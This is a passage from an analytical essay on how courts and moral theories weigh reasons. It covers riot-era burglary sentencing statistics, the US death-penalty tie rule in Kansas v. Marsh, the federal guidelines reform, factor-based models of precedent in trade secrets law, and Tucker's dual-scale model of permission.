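The last row overstates how much harsher individual judges became. The overall average rose more than fourfold, but the average in the Crown Court rose by less than three quarters. The overall average rose more because a far larger share of the riot sentences came from the Crown Court, which deals with more serious cases and passes longer sentences. About two thirds of riot cases went there. Prosecutors had advised that even opportunistic looting was unlikely to be suitable for a magistrates' court, so the choice of court was part of the response to the riots.

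Pina-Sanchez and colleagues studied mitigation using a survey in which Crown Court judges recorded the factors they had taken into account, since average sentences do not show what happened to it. The survey covered 1,405 burglaries of shops and other commercial premises in 2011, of which courts sentenced 718 before August and 687 from August onwards. The share of offenders who went to prison rose from 61.3% to 70.7% overall, and from 46.1% to 91.7% in one Manchester court. There was no such rise for robbery, or for commercial burglary in courts that handled no riot cases.

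The imprisonment rate rose more among first offenders, from 45% to 67%. Pina-Sanchez and colleagues take this as evidence that the riot overwhelmed the mitigating effect of having no previous convictions. But the survey did not record which burglaries took place during the riots. The riots drew many people who had never been in trouble, so looters probably made up a larger share of first offenders than of repeat offenders. The imprisonment rate would then have risen more among first offenders even if judges had given a clean record the same weight as before.

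They also say that good character carried less weight after the riots, but they report that the estimated chance of prison for an offender whose only recorded factor was good character fell from 53% to 46%. Either the two figures were swapped or they count against the claim.

The clearest change was that sentencing became less consistent between courts. After allowing for the recorded factors, differences between courts accounted for 3.2% of the unexplained variation before August and 24.3% afterwards. Some of the increase must have arisen because some courts had many rioters to sentence and others had none. But the courts also had no common guidance on how much a riot should add to a sentence. The senior judge in Manchester set his own higher starting points, which judges elsewhere followed, until the Court of Appeal ruled that Crown Court judges should not issue guidelines.

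Pina-Sanchez and colleagues also think deterrence received too much weight. At Wood Green court in London, the estimated chance of prison for commercial burglary reached 90.2%, almost the same as the national rate for manslaughter. They argue that proportionality limits how far a judge may raise a sentence to deter others. On this view, deterrence may count up to the most severe sentence the crime deserves, and beyond that point it is blocked. The statute requires judges to have regard to punishment, deterrence, rehabilitation, public protection and reparation, but it includes no order of priority or other rule for resolving conflicts between them.

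The Sentencing Council found that sentences for non-domestic burglary rose steeply in mid-August 2011 and stayed high after the riot cases ended. It could not tell whether the riots, the new guideline or both were responsible.

### Do judges really weigh?

Judges say they weigh factors against each other. Jacobson and Hough watched Crown Court judges pass sentence and interviewed judges for *Mitigation*. They found that an offender's personal circumstances could decide whether a judge chose prison or a community penalty. But people do not always know how they reached a decision, and a judge who has to give reasons will naturally mention every factor the law requires. Psychologists have therefore tried to infer how judges decide from the decisions themselves.

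In 2003 Mandeep Dhami published a study of bail decisions in two London courts. She compared a model that weighed and combined the available factors with a much simpler rule, which checks a few factors in turn and gives a strict decision at the first one that favours it. The simple rule predicted the decisions better in both courts. Its factors were what the police, the prosecution or an earlier court had already decided or requested. Under such a rule, even strong ties to the community or the lack of a record would make no difference once the prosecution had opposed bail.

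In 2009, Bettina von Helversen and Jörg Rieskamp used German trial records to study sentences for minor crimes. The most accurate model groups cases by counting their factors, all weighted equally, and then predicts the typical sentence for the group. This is a form of aggregation because all the factors count, as in Prakken's ranking by number of arguments in the debate about the Dutch bill, but it does not give each factor the weight it deserves.

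Such results show which model predicts decisions best, but a model can predict well without describing how anyone reasons. Suppose a weighing model gives every burglar 1 point, subtracts 2 for a clean record, adds 3 if the burglary took place during a riot, and predicts prison if the total is above zero. A rival rule predicts prison for everyone who committed burglary during a riot, and for other burglars only if they have previous convictions. The model and the rule make the same prediction in every case.

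| Burglar | Points | Weighing model | Rival rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Previous convictions, no riot | 1 | Prison | Prison |
| Clean record, no riot | −1 | No prison | No prison |
| Previous convictions, riot | 4 | Prison | Prison |
| Clean record, riot | 2 | Prison | Prison |
| Clean record, riot, other mitigation worth 3 points | −1 | No prison | Prison |

The model and the rule agree about the first four burglars, although the riot outweighs a clean record in the model and blocks it in the rule. If nearly all the cases in a study are of these four types, both will fit the data almost perfectly. They disagree only about the fifth type, which is rare. The same problem affects Dhami's result. Prosecutors see much of the same evidence as the court, so a court that weighed everything carefully would often agree with them. A rule that copied the prosecution would therefore predict that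 court's decisions well.

The statistical model used by Pina-Sanchez and colleagues gives each aggravating or mitigating factor a fixed weight and adds the weights up. Each factor has the same weight whether or not there was a riot, so the model assumes that the riot does not silence mitigation and cannot be used to test whether it does. Testing this would require letting the weight of each mitigating factor change in riot cases, which requires knowing which cases those were.

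Willis is an example of the fifth burglar, with a clean record and a great deal of other mitigation. His trial judge and the Court of Appeal agreed on the length of his sentence and on the mitigating facts, but disagreed on whether to suspend it. The trial judge decided as the rival rule predicts, and the Court of Appeal decided as the weighing model predicts.

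## Weighing in American sentencing: Kansas v. Marsh

The judges in Willis's case could take months off his sentence for the facts in his favour. Jurors in an American capital case usually have to choose between death and life imprisonment, so the law needs a rule for cases where the considerations on each side weigh equally. The Kansas legislature required a death sentence in such cases.

### The statute and the ruling

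Michael Lee Marsh broke into Marry Ane Pusch's home and waited for her to return. Marsh shot and stabbed Pusch when she came in with her 19-month-old daughter. The child died when the house burned. A jury convicted Marsh of both murders and sentenced him to death for the child's murder.

The statute required a death sentence if the jurors found unanimously, and beyond a reasonable doubt, that at least one aggravating circumstance from a statutory list existed and that the mitigating circumstances did not outweigh the aggravating ones. An exact tie, which the courts call equipoise, satisfied the second condition. The Kansas Supreme Court struck the statute down in 2004 because it thought that a tie should go to the defendant when life is at stake. It also ordered a new trial for the child's murder because the trial judge had excluded evidence pointing to another suspect.

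In June 2006 the US Supreme Court upheld the statute by 5 votes to 4. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority in *Kansas v. Marsh* (2006), relied on *Walton v. Arizona* (1990), which had allowed Arizona to make defendants prove that their mitigation was strong enough for leniency. The Kansas law was easier on defendants because it made the prosecution prove that mitigation did not outweigh aggravation. Justice John Paul Stevens objected that the main opinion in *Walton* had never endorsed a death sentence in a tie. Thomas replied that the Court could not have avoided the question, because Walton's complaint was that Arizona required death unless mitigation outweighed aggravation.

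Thomas also argued that the statute was constitutional even without *Walton*. A state must narrow the class of murderers who can face execution, and it must let jurors consider all relevant mitigating evidence. In 1978 the Court had struck down an Ohio law that allowed only three mitigating factors. States therefore may not block mitigating evidence, but the Court had never required them to weigh it in a particular way. Kansas jurors could consider anything they found mitigating, including whether mercy was appropriate.

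Marsh argued that a tie shows the jurors could not decide. Thomas answered that the judge tells jurors beforehand what a tie means, so jurors who find one are choosing death. He wrote, "Weighing is not an end; it is merely a means to reaching a decision." If the jurors cannot agree, the sentence is life.

Justice David Souter, writing for the four dissenters, thought that the Constitution reserves death for the worst offenders. He called it "morally absurd" to require execution when jurors find aggravation and mitigation equally weighty, because they have not found that the defendant is among the worst. The Court had earlier upheld mandatory death sentences from Pennsylvania and California, but the laws in those cases required death when aggravation outweighed mitigation. Thomas replied that those decisions had depended on the jurors' freedom to consider all the mitigation.

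The two justices disagree about which stage of a trial has to pick out the worst offenders. Thomas thinks the state does enough by limiting who is eligible for the death penalty. Souter thinks the final weighing must also select the worst of those who are eligible, and a tie does not do that. His conclusion follows if the Constitution requires this second selection, which the majority denied.

Souter added that DNA tests and other evidence had exposed many wrongful convictions. One study counted 74 people sentenced to death who were exonerated between 1989 and 2003. Thomas considered this irrelevant to a dispute about sentencing. But the facts of the crime are often aggravating circumstances too, and a small mistake about them matters most when the aggravating and mitigating circumstances are nearly equal in weight.

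### Reversing the default

Suppose a juror gives the aggravating circumstances a weight of 6 and the mitigating circumstances a weight of 6. Under the Kansas rule, the juror votes for death. If the statute instead required death only when aggravation outweighed mitigation, the same juror with the same weights would vote for life. If one side weighed 7 and the other 6, the juror would vote the same way under both rules, whichever side was heavier.

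A rule about who bears the burden of proof therefore decides a tied case, rather than the comparison itself. In Alexy's formula, for example, a tie favours the public authority. Under the instruction that the Court had approved for California, jurors were to choose death if aggravation was heavier and life if mitigation was heavier, but the instruction included no rule for ties.

Souter borrowed an image from earlier judgments and compared the Kansas rule to a thumb on death's side of the scale. The image exaggerates the rule's effect. A thumb adds weight, so it could produce a death sentence even when mitigating factors slightly outweighed aggravating ones, say by 6.5 to 6, but the Kansas rule requires a life sentence in that case.

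### Ties, incomparable reasons and doubt

The Kansas court described the problem cases as ones where the two sides "weighed equal" and also as "doubtful cases". Souter used the two descriptions interchangeably, but they can refer to different situations.

A hypothetical defendant killed a shopkeeper to avoid arrest and suffered terrible abuse as a child. One juror thinks that these facts balance exactly, then learns that the defendant once pulled a neighbour out of a burning car. For this juror, mitigation now outweighs aggravation, so she votes for life. Another juror thinks that the killing and the abuse have no common measure, like the reasons facing Sartre's student. For him, even with the rescue, mitigation probably still does not outweigh aggravation, so the literal wording of the statute would still require death.

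A rule for ties covers few cases if jurors can always compare the two sides, because almost any further fact breaks a tie. It covers many more if the two sides are often incomparable, and the choice of default then matters a great deal. The instruction about mercy reliably helps the defendant only when the sides can be compared. A juror who finds an exact tie and thinks mercy appropriate can count it as mitigation and vote for life, but adding mercy to incomparable reasons may leave them incomparable.

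Even when one side is heavier, a juror can be unsure which, so the standard of proof matters. In a footnote in FindLaw's text of the judgment, Justice Antonin Scalia warned that a victory for Marsh might not help defendants. Kansas could have replaced its law with one requiring death if aggravation was probably heavier, which he thought would almost surely produce more death sentences. The table adds a third law that reverses the rule for ties but still requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

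| What the juror believes | Kansas: surely mitigation is not heavier | Scalia's alternative: probably aggravation is heavier | Third law: surely aggravation is heavier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aggravation is certainly heavier | Death | Death | Death |
| The sides are certainly equal | Death | Life | Life |
| The sides are certainly incomparable | Death | Life | Life |
| There is a 60% chance that aggravation is heavier and a 40% chance that mitigation is | Life | Death | Life |
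| Mitigation is certainly heavier | Life | Life | Life |

The fourth row counts against Souter's complaint that in Kansas "equivocal evidence is good enough" for execution, because a juror who reasonably suspects that mitigation is heavier must vote for life. This requirement also makes death sentences based on exact ties less likely, since a juror who makes fine distinctions of weight will rarely be certain that mitigation is not slightly heavier. The rule has most effect on jurors who think in coarse grades, such as "both very serious", or who find the two sides incomparable.

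Scalia's warning is a fair prediction of what a state might do, but it does not justify the rule for ties. His alternative changes both the rule for ties and the standard of proof, and the extra death sentences come from the lower standard of proof. The third law never requires death where the Kansas law requires life.

### When one of the reasons is invalid

The image of the thumb better suits another case from the same year. Ronald Sanders and a companion invaded a man's home, tied up the man and his girlfriend, Janice Allen, and struck both on the head. Allen died. The California jury found four "special circumstances", each enough to make Sanders eligible for the death penalty: he had killed during a robbery, during a burglary and to silence a witness, and the murder was especially "heinous, atrocious, or cruel". The jury sentenced him to death, but the California Supreme Court later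 rejected two of the four findings. The jury could have based the burglary finding on an intent to assault, which was already part of the homicide, and the "heinous, atrocious, or cruel" circumstance was unconstitutionally vague.

Until then, federal courts had answered such challenges by sorting the states into two groups. In a "weighing" state such as Mississippi, jurors weighed mitigation only against aggravating factors from a fixed list. An invalid factor wrongly added weight in favor of death, so the sentence could stand only if a court found the error harmless or a state appeal court reweighed the valid factors. In a "non-weighing" state such as Georgia, jurors had to find at least one listed factor to make the defendant eligible for death, and could then consider everything that counted for or against a death sentence. Because one valid factor was enough for eligibility, losing another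 usually made no difference.

The names are misleading because jurors in the second group of states also weighed factors, and considered more of them. Justice Stephen Breyer suggested calling those states "complete weighing" states.

In *Brown v. Sanders* (2006), another 5 to 4 decision, the U.S. Supreme Court replaced this division with a single test. An invalid factor makes the sentence unconstitutional unless some valid factor allowed the jurors to count the same facts as aggravating. Sanders lost because California told jurors to consider the circumstances of the crime, which covered all the facts behind the two rejected findings. The test assumes that the jurors heard only proper evidence. If an invalid factor let in improper evidence, the defendant has a separate ground for reversal.

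Prakken's principle that flawed arguments do not join a combination needs care here, because the flaw was in the legal category "heinous", and the brutal facts could still support a death sentence without it. Suppose that, ignoring the burglary, the robbery and the killing of a witness each have a weight of 3, the brutality 2 and the mitigation 7. If the jurors could properly consider the brutality, aggravation outweighs mitigation by 8 to 7. If the brutality could count only through the invalid category, the proper total for aggravation is 6, so the defendant should have received a life sentence, and the Court's test detects the error.

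Stevens, dissenting, worried about a different error. The jurors might have counted the brutality twice, once as a circumstance of the crime and again as a finding of heinousness, or given it extra weight because the legislature had singled it out. If mitigation weighs 9 and aggravation should weigh 8, double counting that raises aggravation to 10 produces a death sentence. The test does not detect this error because the jurors were allowed to consider the brutality anyway. The majority followed a 1983 decision that had treated the extra emphasis from such a statutory label as inconsequential and not a constitutional defect. English sentencing guidelines expressly forbid this kind of double counting, so it is odd that the US Constitution permits it when the sentence is death.

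Breyer would have required courts in every state to ask whether the invalid factor had harmed the defendant. That would at least have made them look for double counting, though it would be hard to find because jurors do not report how much weight they give each factor.

The Supreme Court has overruled neither decision. In another Kansas case in 2016, it held that judges need not tell jurors that mitigating circumstances don't have to be proved beyond a reasonable doubt. In 2020 it confirmed that a state appeal court may itself reweigh aggravating and mitigating circumstances after an earlier court has wrongly ignored mitigating evidence. Kansas still sentences people to death, though it has executed nobody since 1965. Salina Post's *Kansas Supreme Court makes ruling in 'Wichita massacre'* (2026) reports that in June the state's highest court upheld the death sentences of the brothers Jonathan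 and Reginald Carr.

### The federal guidelines without departures

Most federal sentencing is about the length of a prison term. The federal guidelines give a range for each combination of offence and criminal record, such as 24 to 30 months. Under the original design, as the U.S. Sentencing Commission describes it, judges had to stay within the range unless a case had atypical features, and then they could depart from it. In 2005, in *United States v. Booker*, the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory. Judges then followed three steps:

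1. Calculate the range.
2. Consider departures, which were exceptions that the guidelines manual authorised.
3. Consider the general factors that Congress had listed in a statute, including the nature of the offence and the defendant's history and character. A sentence outside the range on this basis is a variance.

The second step ended on 1 November 2025. According to the Federal Register (2025), the Commission deleted most departures from the manual but kept the provision for defendants who help the authorities. Judges now calculate the range and then consider the general factors. They were already doing much of this, since departures had declined for two decades while judges relied more on variances (U.S. Sentencing Commission, *2025 Amendments in Brief*, 2025).

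The deleted provisions, preserved in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Compilation of Deleted Departure Provisions* (2025), also listed reasons that judges were not to use for a departure. Judges were not to shorten a sentence because of a gambling addiction or a disadvantaged upbringing. They could consider an employment record only if it was exceptional. The loss of a defendant's care for family could justify a departure only under strict conditions, for instance that no available programme could replace that care.

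Suppose Dana has embezzled money and faces a sentencing range of 24 to 30 months. She is addicted to gambling, has worked steadily for twenty years and looks after her disabled brother, although a local charity could take over his care. The old second step blocked her addiction as a reason, and her other two reasons probably did not meet their conditions. In the third step, however, the judge could consider all three together and shorten her sentence, because the blocks applied only to departures. Now the judge considers Dana's reasons only once, in the general weighing.

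This is why the Commission expects the change to be "outcome neutral". It says that judges may still rely on any fact that would once have justified a departure. The prediction is plausible for judges who already preferred variances, but judges who took the list seriously have lost some guidance about which facts the Commission considered out of the ordinary. The statute contains only broad considerations, without weights. Lawyers may also get less warning, because the Supreme Court held in 2008 that the procedural rule requiring reasonable notice of departures does not apply to variances.

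The statute gives some guidance on ties because it requires a sentence that is sufficient but no greater than necessary. If 24 and 30 months would serve its purposes equally well, Dana should get 24. Kansas, by contrast, resolves ties in favor of the harsher sentence.

The Commission has since begun to shorten the first step as well. Davis Vanguard's *U.S. Sentencing Commission Adopts Amendments to Simplify Federal Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) reports that the Commission will eliminate more than two dozen offence characteristics that judges rarely or never apply. Once a characteristic is eliminated, the underlying fact no longer has a fixed effect on the calculated range, but a judge can still weigh it among the general factors.

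## Weights taken from precedent: a trade secrets dispute

Unlike jurors, judges in common law countries usually publish the reasons for their decisions, and later courts have to respect those decisions. Past cases can therefore show which reasons outweigh others, without anyone assigning numerical weights.

Much of the research on taking weights from precedent uses American trade secrets law. In a typical case, a company (the plaintiff) sues a competitor (the defendant) for using its confidential information. Security measures taken by the company favour the plaintiff, while its disclosure of the information in a public forum favours the defendant. Researchers call these types of fact "factors".

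### Arguing from similar cases

HYPO, a program that Kevin Ashley and Edwina Rissland developed in the 1980s, finds the precedents that have most in common with a new dispute. *Computational Models of Legal Argument* (Bench-Capon, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025) shows how HYPO handles *USM v. Marson Fastener*, a Massachusetts case from 1979. The defendant can cite *Automated Systems*, where the defendant won after the plaintiff had disclosed its information to outsiders and in negotiations. The plaintiff can reply that it took security measures, unlike the plaintiff in *Automated Systems*, and cite *Space Aero* in its favour. The defendant then looks for differences between *Space Aero* and the present case. HYPO produces these arguments but leaves the user to judge which side's are better.

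Ashley and Vincent Aleven designed its successor, CATO, to teach law students how to distinguish cases. CATO's factors either apply or do not, and a hierarchy connects them to more general questions, such as whether the parties had a confidential relationship. Suppose a plaintiff cites a precedent that involved a non-competition agreement, and the new case has none. The plaintiff can play down the difference if the new defendant knew that the information was confidential, because that knowledge, like the agreement, is a reason to find a confidential relationship.

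### What a decision ranks

Horty's reason model, which draws on work by the legal philosopher Grant Lamond, says when precedents settle a new case. Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, sets out its definitions. A precedent consists of the factors that were present, the outcome, and the court's stated reason R, which is a set of factors that were present and favoured the winner. The decision ranks sets of factors as follows:

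- Let U be any set of factors that were present and favoured the loser.
- Let V be any set of factors that favour the winner and include all of R.
- Then V has priority over U, written U < V.

The stated reason therefore outweighs everything on the losing side, whether we take the loser's factors separately or together.

The priorities from all the precedents form a single order. This order is inconsistent if it contains two sets of reasons that each have priority over the other. A court may decide for one side on the basis of a reason only if the order would remain consistent after the decision is added. If no reason for one side passes this test, the other side must win.

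### Two precedents and a new dispute

Two invented precedents show how this works. In the paint case, the plaintiff had taken security measures and the defendant knew the formula was confidential, but the plaintiff had disclosed it in negotiations with the defendant. The plaintiff won because of the security measures, which therefore have priority over disclosure in negotiations. In the valve case, the plaintiff had taken security measures but had presented its design in a public forum. The defendant won because of the public disclosure, which therefore has priority over security measures.

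Now a glue manufacturer sues a competitor. The manufacturer disclosed its recipe both in negotiations with the defendant and in a public forum, and the only factor in its favour is that it took security measures. If the manufacturer won, security measures would have priority over public disclosure, which contradicts the valve case, so the defendant must win. The court can base its decision on the public disclosure, with or without the negotiations. It cannot rely on the negotiations alone, because that would contradict the paint case.

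Suppose the defendant also knew that the recipe was confidential. No court has weighed such knowledge against public disclosure, so the court is now free to decide either way. It can find for the defendant because of the public disclosure, or for the manufacturer because of the defendant's knowledge, either alone or together with the security measures. If it relies on both the knowledge and the security measures, its decision leaves open whether the knowledge would have been enough by itself.

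Public disclosure outweighed the security measures in the valve case, but they can still form part of a winning reason. If disclosure had blocked them instead, the manufacturer could rely only on the defendant's knowledge, and a court that considered this too weak on its own would have to find for the defendant.

The model assumes that adding factors on one side never weakens that side. This assumption can fail when Rosa decides whether to run. Suppose she treats her past decisions as precedents, and she once stayed in on a hot, dry day because of the heat, although she had not run for two days. The model then requires her to stay in on a hot, wet day, even though the rain makes the heat bearable. She can avoid this by treating rain in hot weather as a factor in favour of running. Lawyers who use the model have to watch for similar interactions when they define their factors.

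### Following only weaker precedents

Horty also described a less demanding result model, which ignores the reasons that courts state. Under this model, a later court must follow a precedent only if the new case is at least as strong for the side that won, meaning that all the winner's factors are present again and the loser has no new ones.

Suppose that in a new case the plaintiff took security measures and disclosed its information only in negotiations. The plaintiff must win on the reason model, because the court in the paint case relied on security measures. But the defendant in the paint case also knew that the formula was confidential. The new case lacks that factor and is therefore weaker for the plaintiff, so the court may decide either way on the result model.

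| Factors for the plaintiff | Factors for the defendant | Reason model | Result model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security measures | Negotiations | Plaintiff must win | Court is free |
| Security measures | Negotiations, public disclosure | Defendant must win | Defendant must win |
| Security measures, defendant's knowledge | Negotiations, public disclosure | Court is free | Court is free |

The first row depends on how seriously later courts take the stated reason. A court that wants to avoid the paint case might say that the decision really rested on security measures and the defendant's knowledge together. Mullins calls this restrictive reinterpretation and cites an old English doctrine that made employees, not their employers, liable for injuries to fellow employees. The House of Lords avoided the doctrine by reading the earlier cases as covering only employees engaged in the same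 activity.

If courts could reinterpret every precedent this way, each decision would end up resting on all the winner's factors, and the reason model would require exactly what the result model requires. Mullins replies that reinterpretation is a limited form of overruling, because it removes priorities from the order, whereas distinguishing a precedent adds them. Reinterpretation is also harder to justify once several courts have relied on the same reason. Suppose a second plaintiff won because of its security measures against a defendant who had no idea that the information was confidential. That decision could not have rested on the defendant's knowledge, so reinterpreting the paint case alone would look opportunistic.

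### A factor that always wins

A ranking of sets can also give one factor the last word. Prakken shows this with the part of CATO's hierarchy that concerns whether the plaintiff made efforts to keep its information secret. Three factors support the answer yes: security measures, efforts towards the defendant and efforts towards outsiders. Three support the answer no: a lack of security measures, a waiver of confidentiality and disclosure in a public forum. Latifa Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues had written a program that checks a list of rules about these factors in order and applies the first one that fits. Prakken translates the rules into preferences between sets of arguments, for use in the model that he applied to the bill on minimum sentences:

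- Any set that includes a waiver defeats every set on the other side. The same is true of any set that includes a lack of security measures.
- Any set that includes public disclosure defeats security measures, efforts towards the defendant, or both together.
- Any set that includes efforts towards outsiders defeats public disclosure if that is the only argument on the other side.

The second and third preferences describe ordinary weighing, in which the result depends on what else is present. The first works like a blocking rule, because no combination of efforts can defeat a waiver, but it does not make the losing arguments inapplicable. Suppose the plaintiff signed a waiver and the court finds that the defendant obtained it by fraud, so that it is no reason to deny that the plaintiff kept its secret. The arguments from the plaintiff's efforts can then count, whereas a rule that blocked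 them whenever a plaintiff had signed a waiver would still exclude them.

Prakken's version also builds the losing arguments, which could help to explain a decision. In many cases the program builds only the winning ones.

Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues based their rules on their own opinion of which factors matter more. In Horty's model, a single precedent could establish the priority of waivers. Suppose a plaintiff had made all three kinds of effort, and a court decided against it solely because of a waiver. The waiver then has priority over every combination of those three factors, but not over factors absent from that case. If a later plaintiff had withdrawn its waiver before the defendant saw the information, and this counts as a factor in its favour, the precedent does not bind the court. The Dutch sale rule had a similar limit, since it excluded only the principles that the legislature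 had weighed.

### Precedents that conflict

The reason model assumes that the existing precedents are consistent, which is unrealistic. Suppose that in a third precedent, about a lens coating, the court found for the plaintiff because of the plaintiff's security measures. The defendant knew that the information was confidential, but the plaintiff had disclosed it in a public forum. This decision contradicts the valve case. The order is now inconsistent whatever the next court does, so the model would permit no decision in any dispute.

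Canavotto's *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* develops Horty's suggestion that courts be required only to avoid adding new inconsistencies. In the glue dispute where the defendant knew that the recipe was confidential, the court can no longer rule for the defendant on the basis of the public disclosure alone, because the lens case gives security measures and the defendant's knowledge together priority over it. Nor can the court rule for the manufacturer on the basis of its security measures alone, because the valve case gives the two disclosures together priority over them. The court can still rule for either side if it relies on both of that side's factors.

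Canavotto proves that at least one decision is always permissible, so a court never has to decide for both sides at once. Canavotto also shows that a court with 100 precedents for each side needs at most 300 comparisons to check a proposed decision, even though CATO's 26 factors produce 2²⁶, or about 67 million, pairs of opposing sets that might conflict.

This solution treats all precedents alike, while real courts also consider who decided a case and when. In *When Precedents Clash*, Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024) first remove precedents that a court with the power to do so has overruled, and those decided *per incuriam*, meaning in ignorance of a binding precedent. They then resolve conflicts between the rest by court hierarchy and date. If the court in the lens case was bound by the valve decision but did not know about it, this method removes the lens decision and with it the conflict.

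### Factors that come in degrees

CATO's factors are crude. They treat a plaintiff who told seven outsiders about its process the same as one who told 150. HYPO could represent the difference. In an example from Bench-Capon and colleagues, the defendant cites *Crown Industries*, where the plaintiff had told 150 outsiders. A plaintiff who told only seven can argue that the defendant in *Crown Industries* would not have won if the plaintiff there had told only 50.

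Adding degrees to the reason model has the unwelcome effect of making it indistinguishable from the result model, as Broughton (2025) explains in *Weakening the Plaintiff's Case Without Strengthening the Defendant's*. Suppose a plaintiff with ten security measures won because it had at least four. In an otherwise identical case, the next plaintiff has six. The first court's reason still applies, so the plaintiff should win. But the defendant can now point out that the plaintiff has no more than six measures. That was not true in the precedent, so the precedent does not rank any reason above it, and the court is free to decide either way.

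With simple factors, one side's case can become weaker without the other's becoming stronger. If the defendant bribed an employee, that helps the plaintiff, but the absence of a bribe is not a reason to find for the defendant. Broughton notes that its absence may still make the defendant more likely to win. When factors come in degrees, anything that weakens the plaintiff's case gives the defendant a new reason. Horty has proposed strengthening the order so that relying on some of these new reasons would contradict the precedent. His proposal seems right for the example, since the first court considered four measures sufficient.

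Trevor Bench-Capon objected that some hierarchical models of precedent ignore how strongly the basic facts support an intermediate conclusion, such as that the plaintiff tried to keep its information secret. Prakken and van Woerkom (2025) reply in *Defending the hierarchical result models of precedential constraint* that some of his examples treat the intermediate conclusion itself as a matter of degree, and that a version of the result model with degrees can handle those examples.

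### Do precedents lay down rules?

Many lawyers would say that a court lays down a rule when it decides a case, and that later courts apply the rule instead of comparing sets of factors. On this view, the valve case established that a plaintiff who discloses its information in a public forum loses. The usual version of this view lets a later court narrow the rule if the narrower rule still gives the right result in the earlier cases that relied on the original. In the glue dispute, the court could add "unless the defendant knew that the information was confidential".

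In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, Horty (2015) proves that this version is equivalent to a model based on priorities among reasons. The two therefore permit the same decisions and differ only in how they interpret what courts do. Horty thinks that courts gradually build a shared ranking of reasons. Horty (2025) develops this account in a book on precedent and applies it to vague terms and exceptions to rules.

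A stricter view leads to different decisions. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) describes a strict model in which a precedent is binding whenever its reason applies to the new case. If the valve case were the only precedent, the glue manufacturer would lose even if the defendant knew that the recipe was confidential, because both cases involve public disclosure. Adding the paint case would make the strict model require opposite outcomes, because the manufacturer also took security measures, whereas the two precedents are consistent under the reason model. The legal theorist Larry Alexander defends a strict approach for courts that cannot or will not overrule the precedent, and Broughton has argued that it describes how higher courts in the United States bind lower ones. A strict approach makes decisions easier to predict when only one precedent applies,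 but it lets the court in the valve case block a factor that nobody had raised before it.

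## Permission and requirement: a child custody decision

When the glue manufacturer's competitor knew that the recipe was confidential, the court could decide for either side because no precedent had ranked the reasons. People can also be free to choose when they know exactly how much each reason weighs, especially if the better option would require a great sacrifice from them. Such cases suggest that a reason needs more than one weight.

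### Tom and the burning building again

Tom may decline to suffer severe burns to save the child in the burning building, but he may not stand by when he could keep his lunch promise. One solution was to count avoiding the burns as a reason for standing by only when comparing it with the rescue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with weights of 100 for the child's life, 25 for the promise and 500 for avoiding the burns. The reasons then favour standing by over the rescue by 500 to 100, and lunch over standing by by 25 to 0.

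Suppose an option is permissible only when no alternative outweighs it. If the reason to save the child from the fire weighs 100 and Tom's burns weigh more, he may stand by, but he is also forbidden to save the child. If the burns weigh less than 100, he must save the child. He is free to choose only if both weigh exactly 100. Even then, if the child is holding a small dog, the added reason to save the dog breaks the tie, and Tom must go into the fire.

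The philosopher Ruth Chang holds that two reasons can be "on a par", meaning that neither outweighs the other although they are not exactly equal. A small improvement to one normally leaves them on a par, so the dog would make no difference. But the rescue is morally better than standing by, so Tom presumably has weightier reason for it. Parity therefore cannot explain why he may choose the worse option.

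We could instead keep one weight and relax the test, so that an option is permissible unless the reasons against it are more than twice as heavy as the reasons for it. This gives the same latitude whatever the reasons are. If Tom could carry two children out as easily as one, it would be permissible for him to leave one behind, because 200 is no more than twice 100.

### Two weights and two scales

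Philosophers who follow Josh Gert give each reason two weights: a justifying weight, which is how strongly it counts toward making an option permissible, and a requiring weight, which is how strongly it counts toward making the alternatives impermissible. Avoiding severe burns has a great deal of justifying weight, because it makes staying out of the fire permissible, but little or no requiring weight, because it doesn't make going in impermissible. Saving the child's life has plenty of both kinds of weight.

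Tucker (2020), in *The Dual Scale Model of Weighing Reasons*, compares two options on two scales:

- The permission scale compares an option's justifying weight with its rival's requiring weight. The option is permissible if its justifying weight is at least as great.
- The commitment scale compares the option's requiring weight with its rival's justifying weight. If the requiring weight is greater, the option is a commitment, which means that the rival is impermissible.

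An option is required if it is both permissible and a commitment. When there are more than two options, Tucker's *The Weight of Reasons* uses a separate scale to compare an option with each alternative, and the option is permissible only if it passes every comparison.

*Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation* (Yu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists the weights from Tucker's book for Tom's case. Each pair of numbers gives the justifying weight first and the requiring weight second.

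| Contest | First option | Second option | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lunch or standing by | 25, 25 | 0, 0 | Standing by is impermissible |
| Lunch or rescue | 525, 25 | 100, 100 | Both are permissible |
| Rescue or standing by | 100, 100 | 500, 0 | Both are permissible |

Going to lunch has a justifying weight of 525 against the rescue because it keeps the promise (25) and avoids the burns (500). Tom may therefore go to lunch or attempt the rescue, but he may not stand by. Horty's logic did not give this result. It follows here because lunch is compared with standing by without considering the rescue.

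A reason can now be outweighed in one role but not in the other. Tom is not required to attempt the rescue, because the requiring weight of the child's life, 100, is less than the justifying weight of avoiding burns, 500. But the child's life still justifies breaking his promise, because its justifying weight of 100 exceeds the promise's requiring weight of 25. If a firefighter lends Tom a fireproof suit, the reason to avoid burns no longer applies, and the requiring weight of the child's life means he must attempt the rescue.

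Giving reasons two separate weights also makes dilemmas possible. Tucker imagines someone who has foolishly made it his deepest aim to punch every brick wall he finds. The aim has a requiring weight of 100 and no justifying weight, while the harm of punching a wall has 50 of each. Punching is impermissible because the aim's justifying weight of 0 is less than the harm's requiring weight of 50. Not punching is also impermissible, because the harm's justifying weight of 50 is less than the aim's requiring weight of 100.

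### Two parents and a third option

Yu and colleagues apply the same mechanism to judges in civil law countries, where the law usually prescribes the outcome but leaves custody to the judge's discretion. The judge has to secure the best interests of the child, examine every relevant aspect of the case impartially and give reasons for the decision. Yu and colleagues claim only that the structure of Tucker's ethical theory applies to law. They invented the case and chose its weights for illustration.

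In the simplest version, the judge can give custody to the father or the mother. The child has a stronger emotional bond with the father, which has a justifying weight of 7 and a requiring weight of 3. The mother lives in a better school district, which has a justifying weight of 6 and a requiring weight of 2. The judge may choose either parent because the justifying weight for each is at least as great as the requiring weight for the other (7 against 2 for the father, 6 against 3 for the mother).

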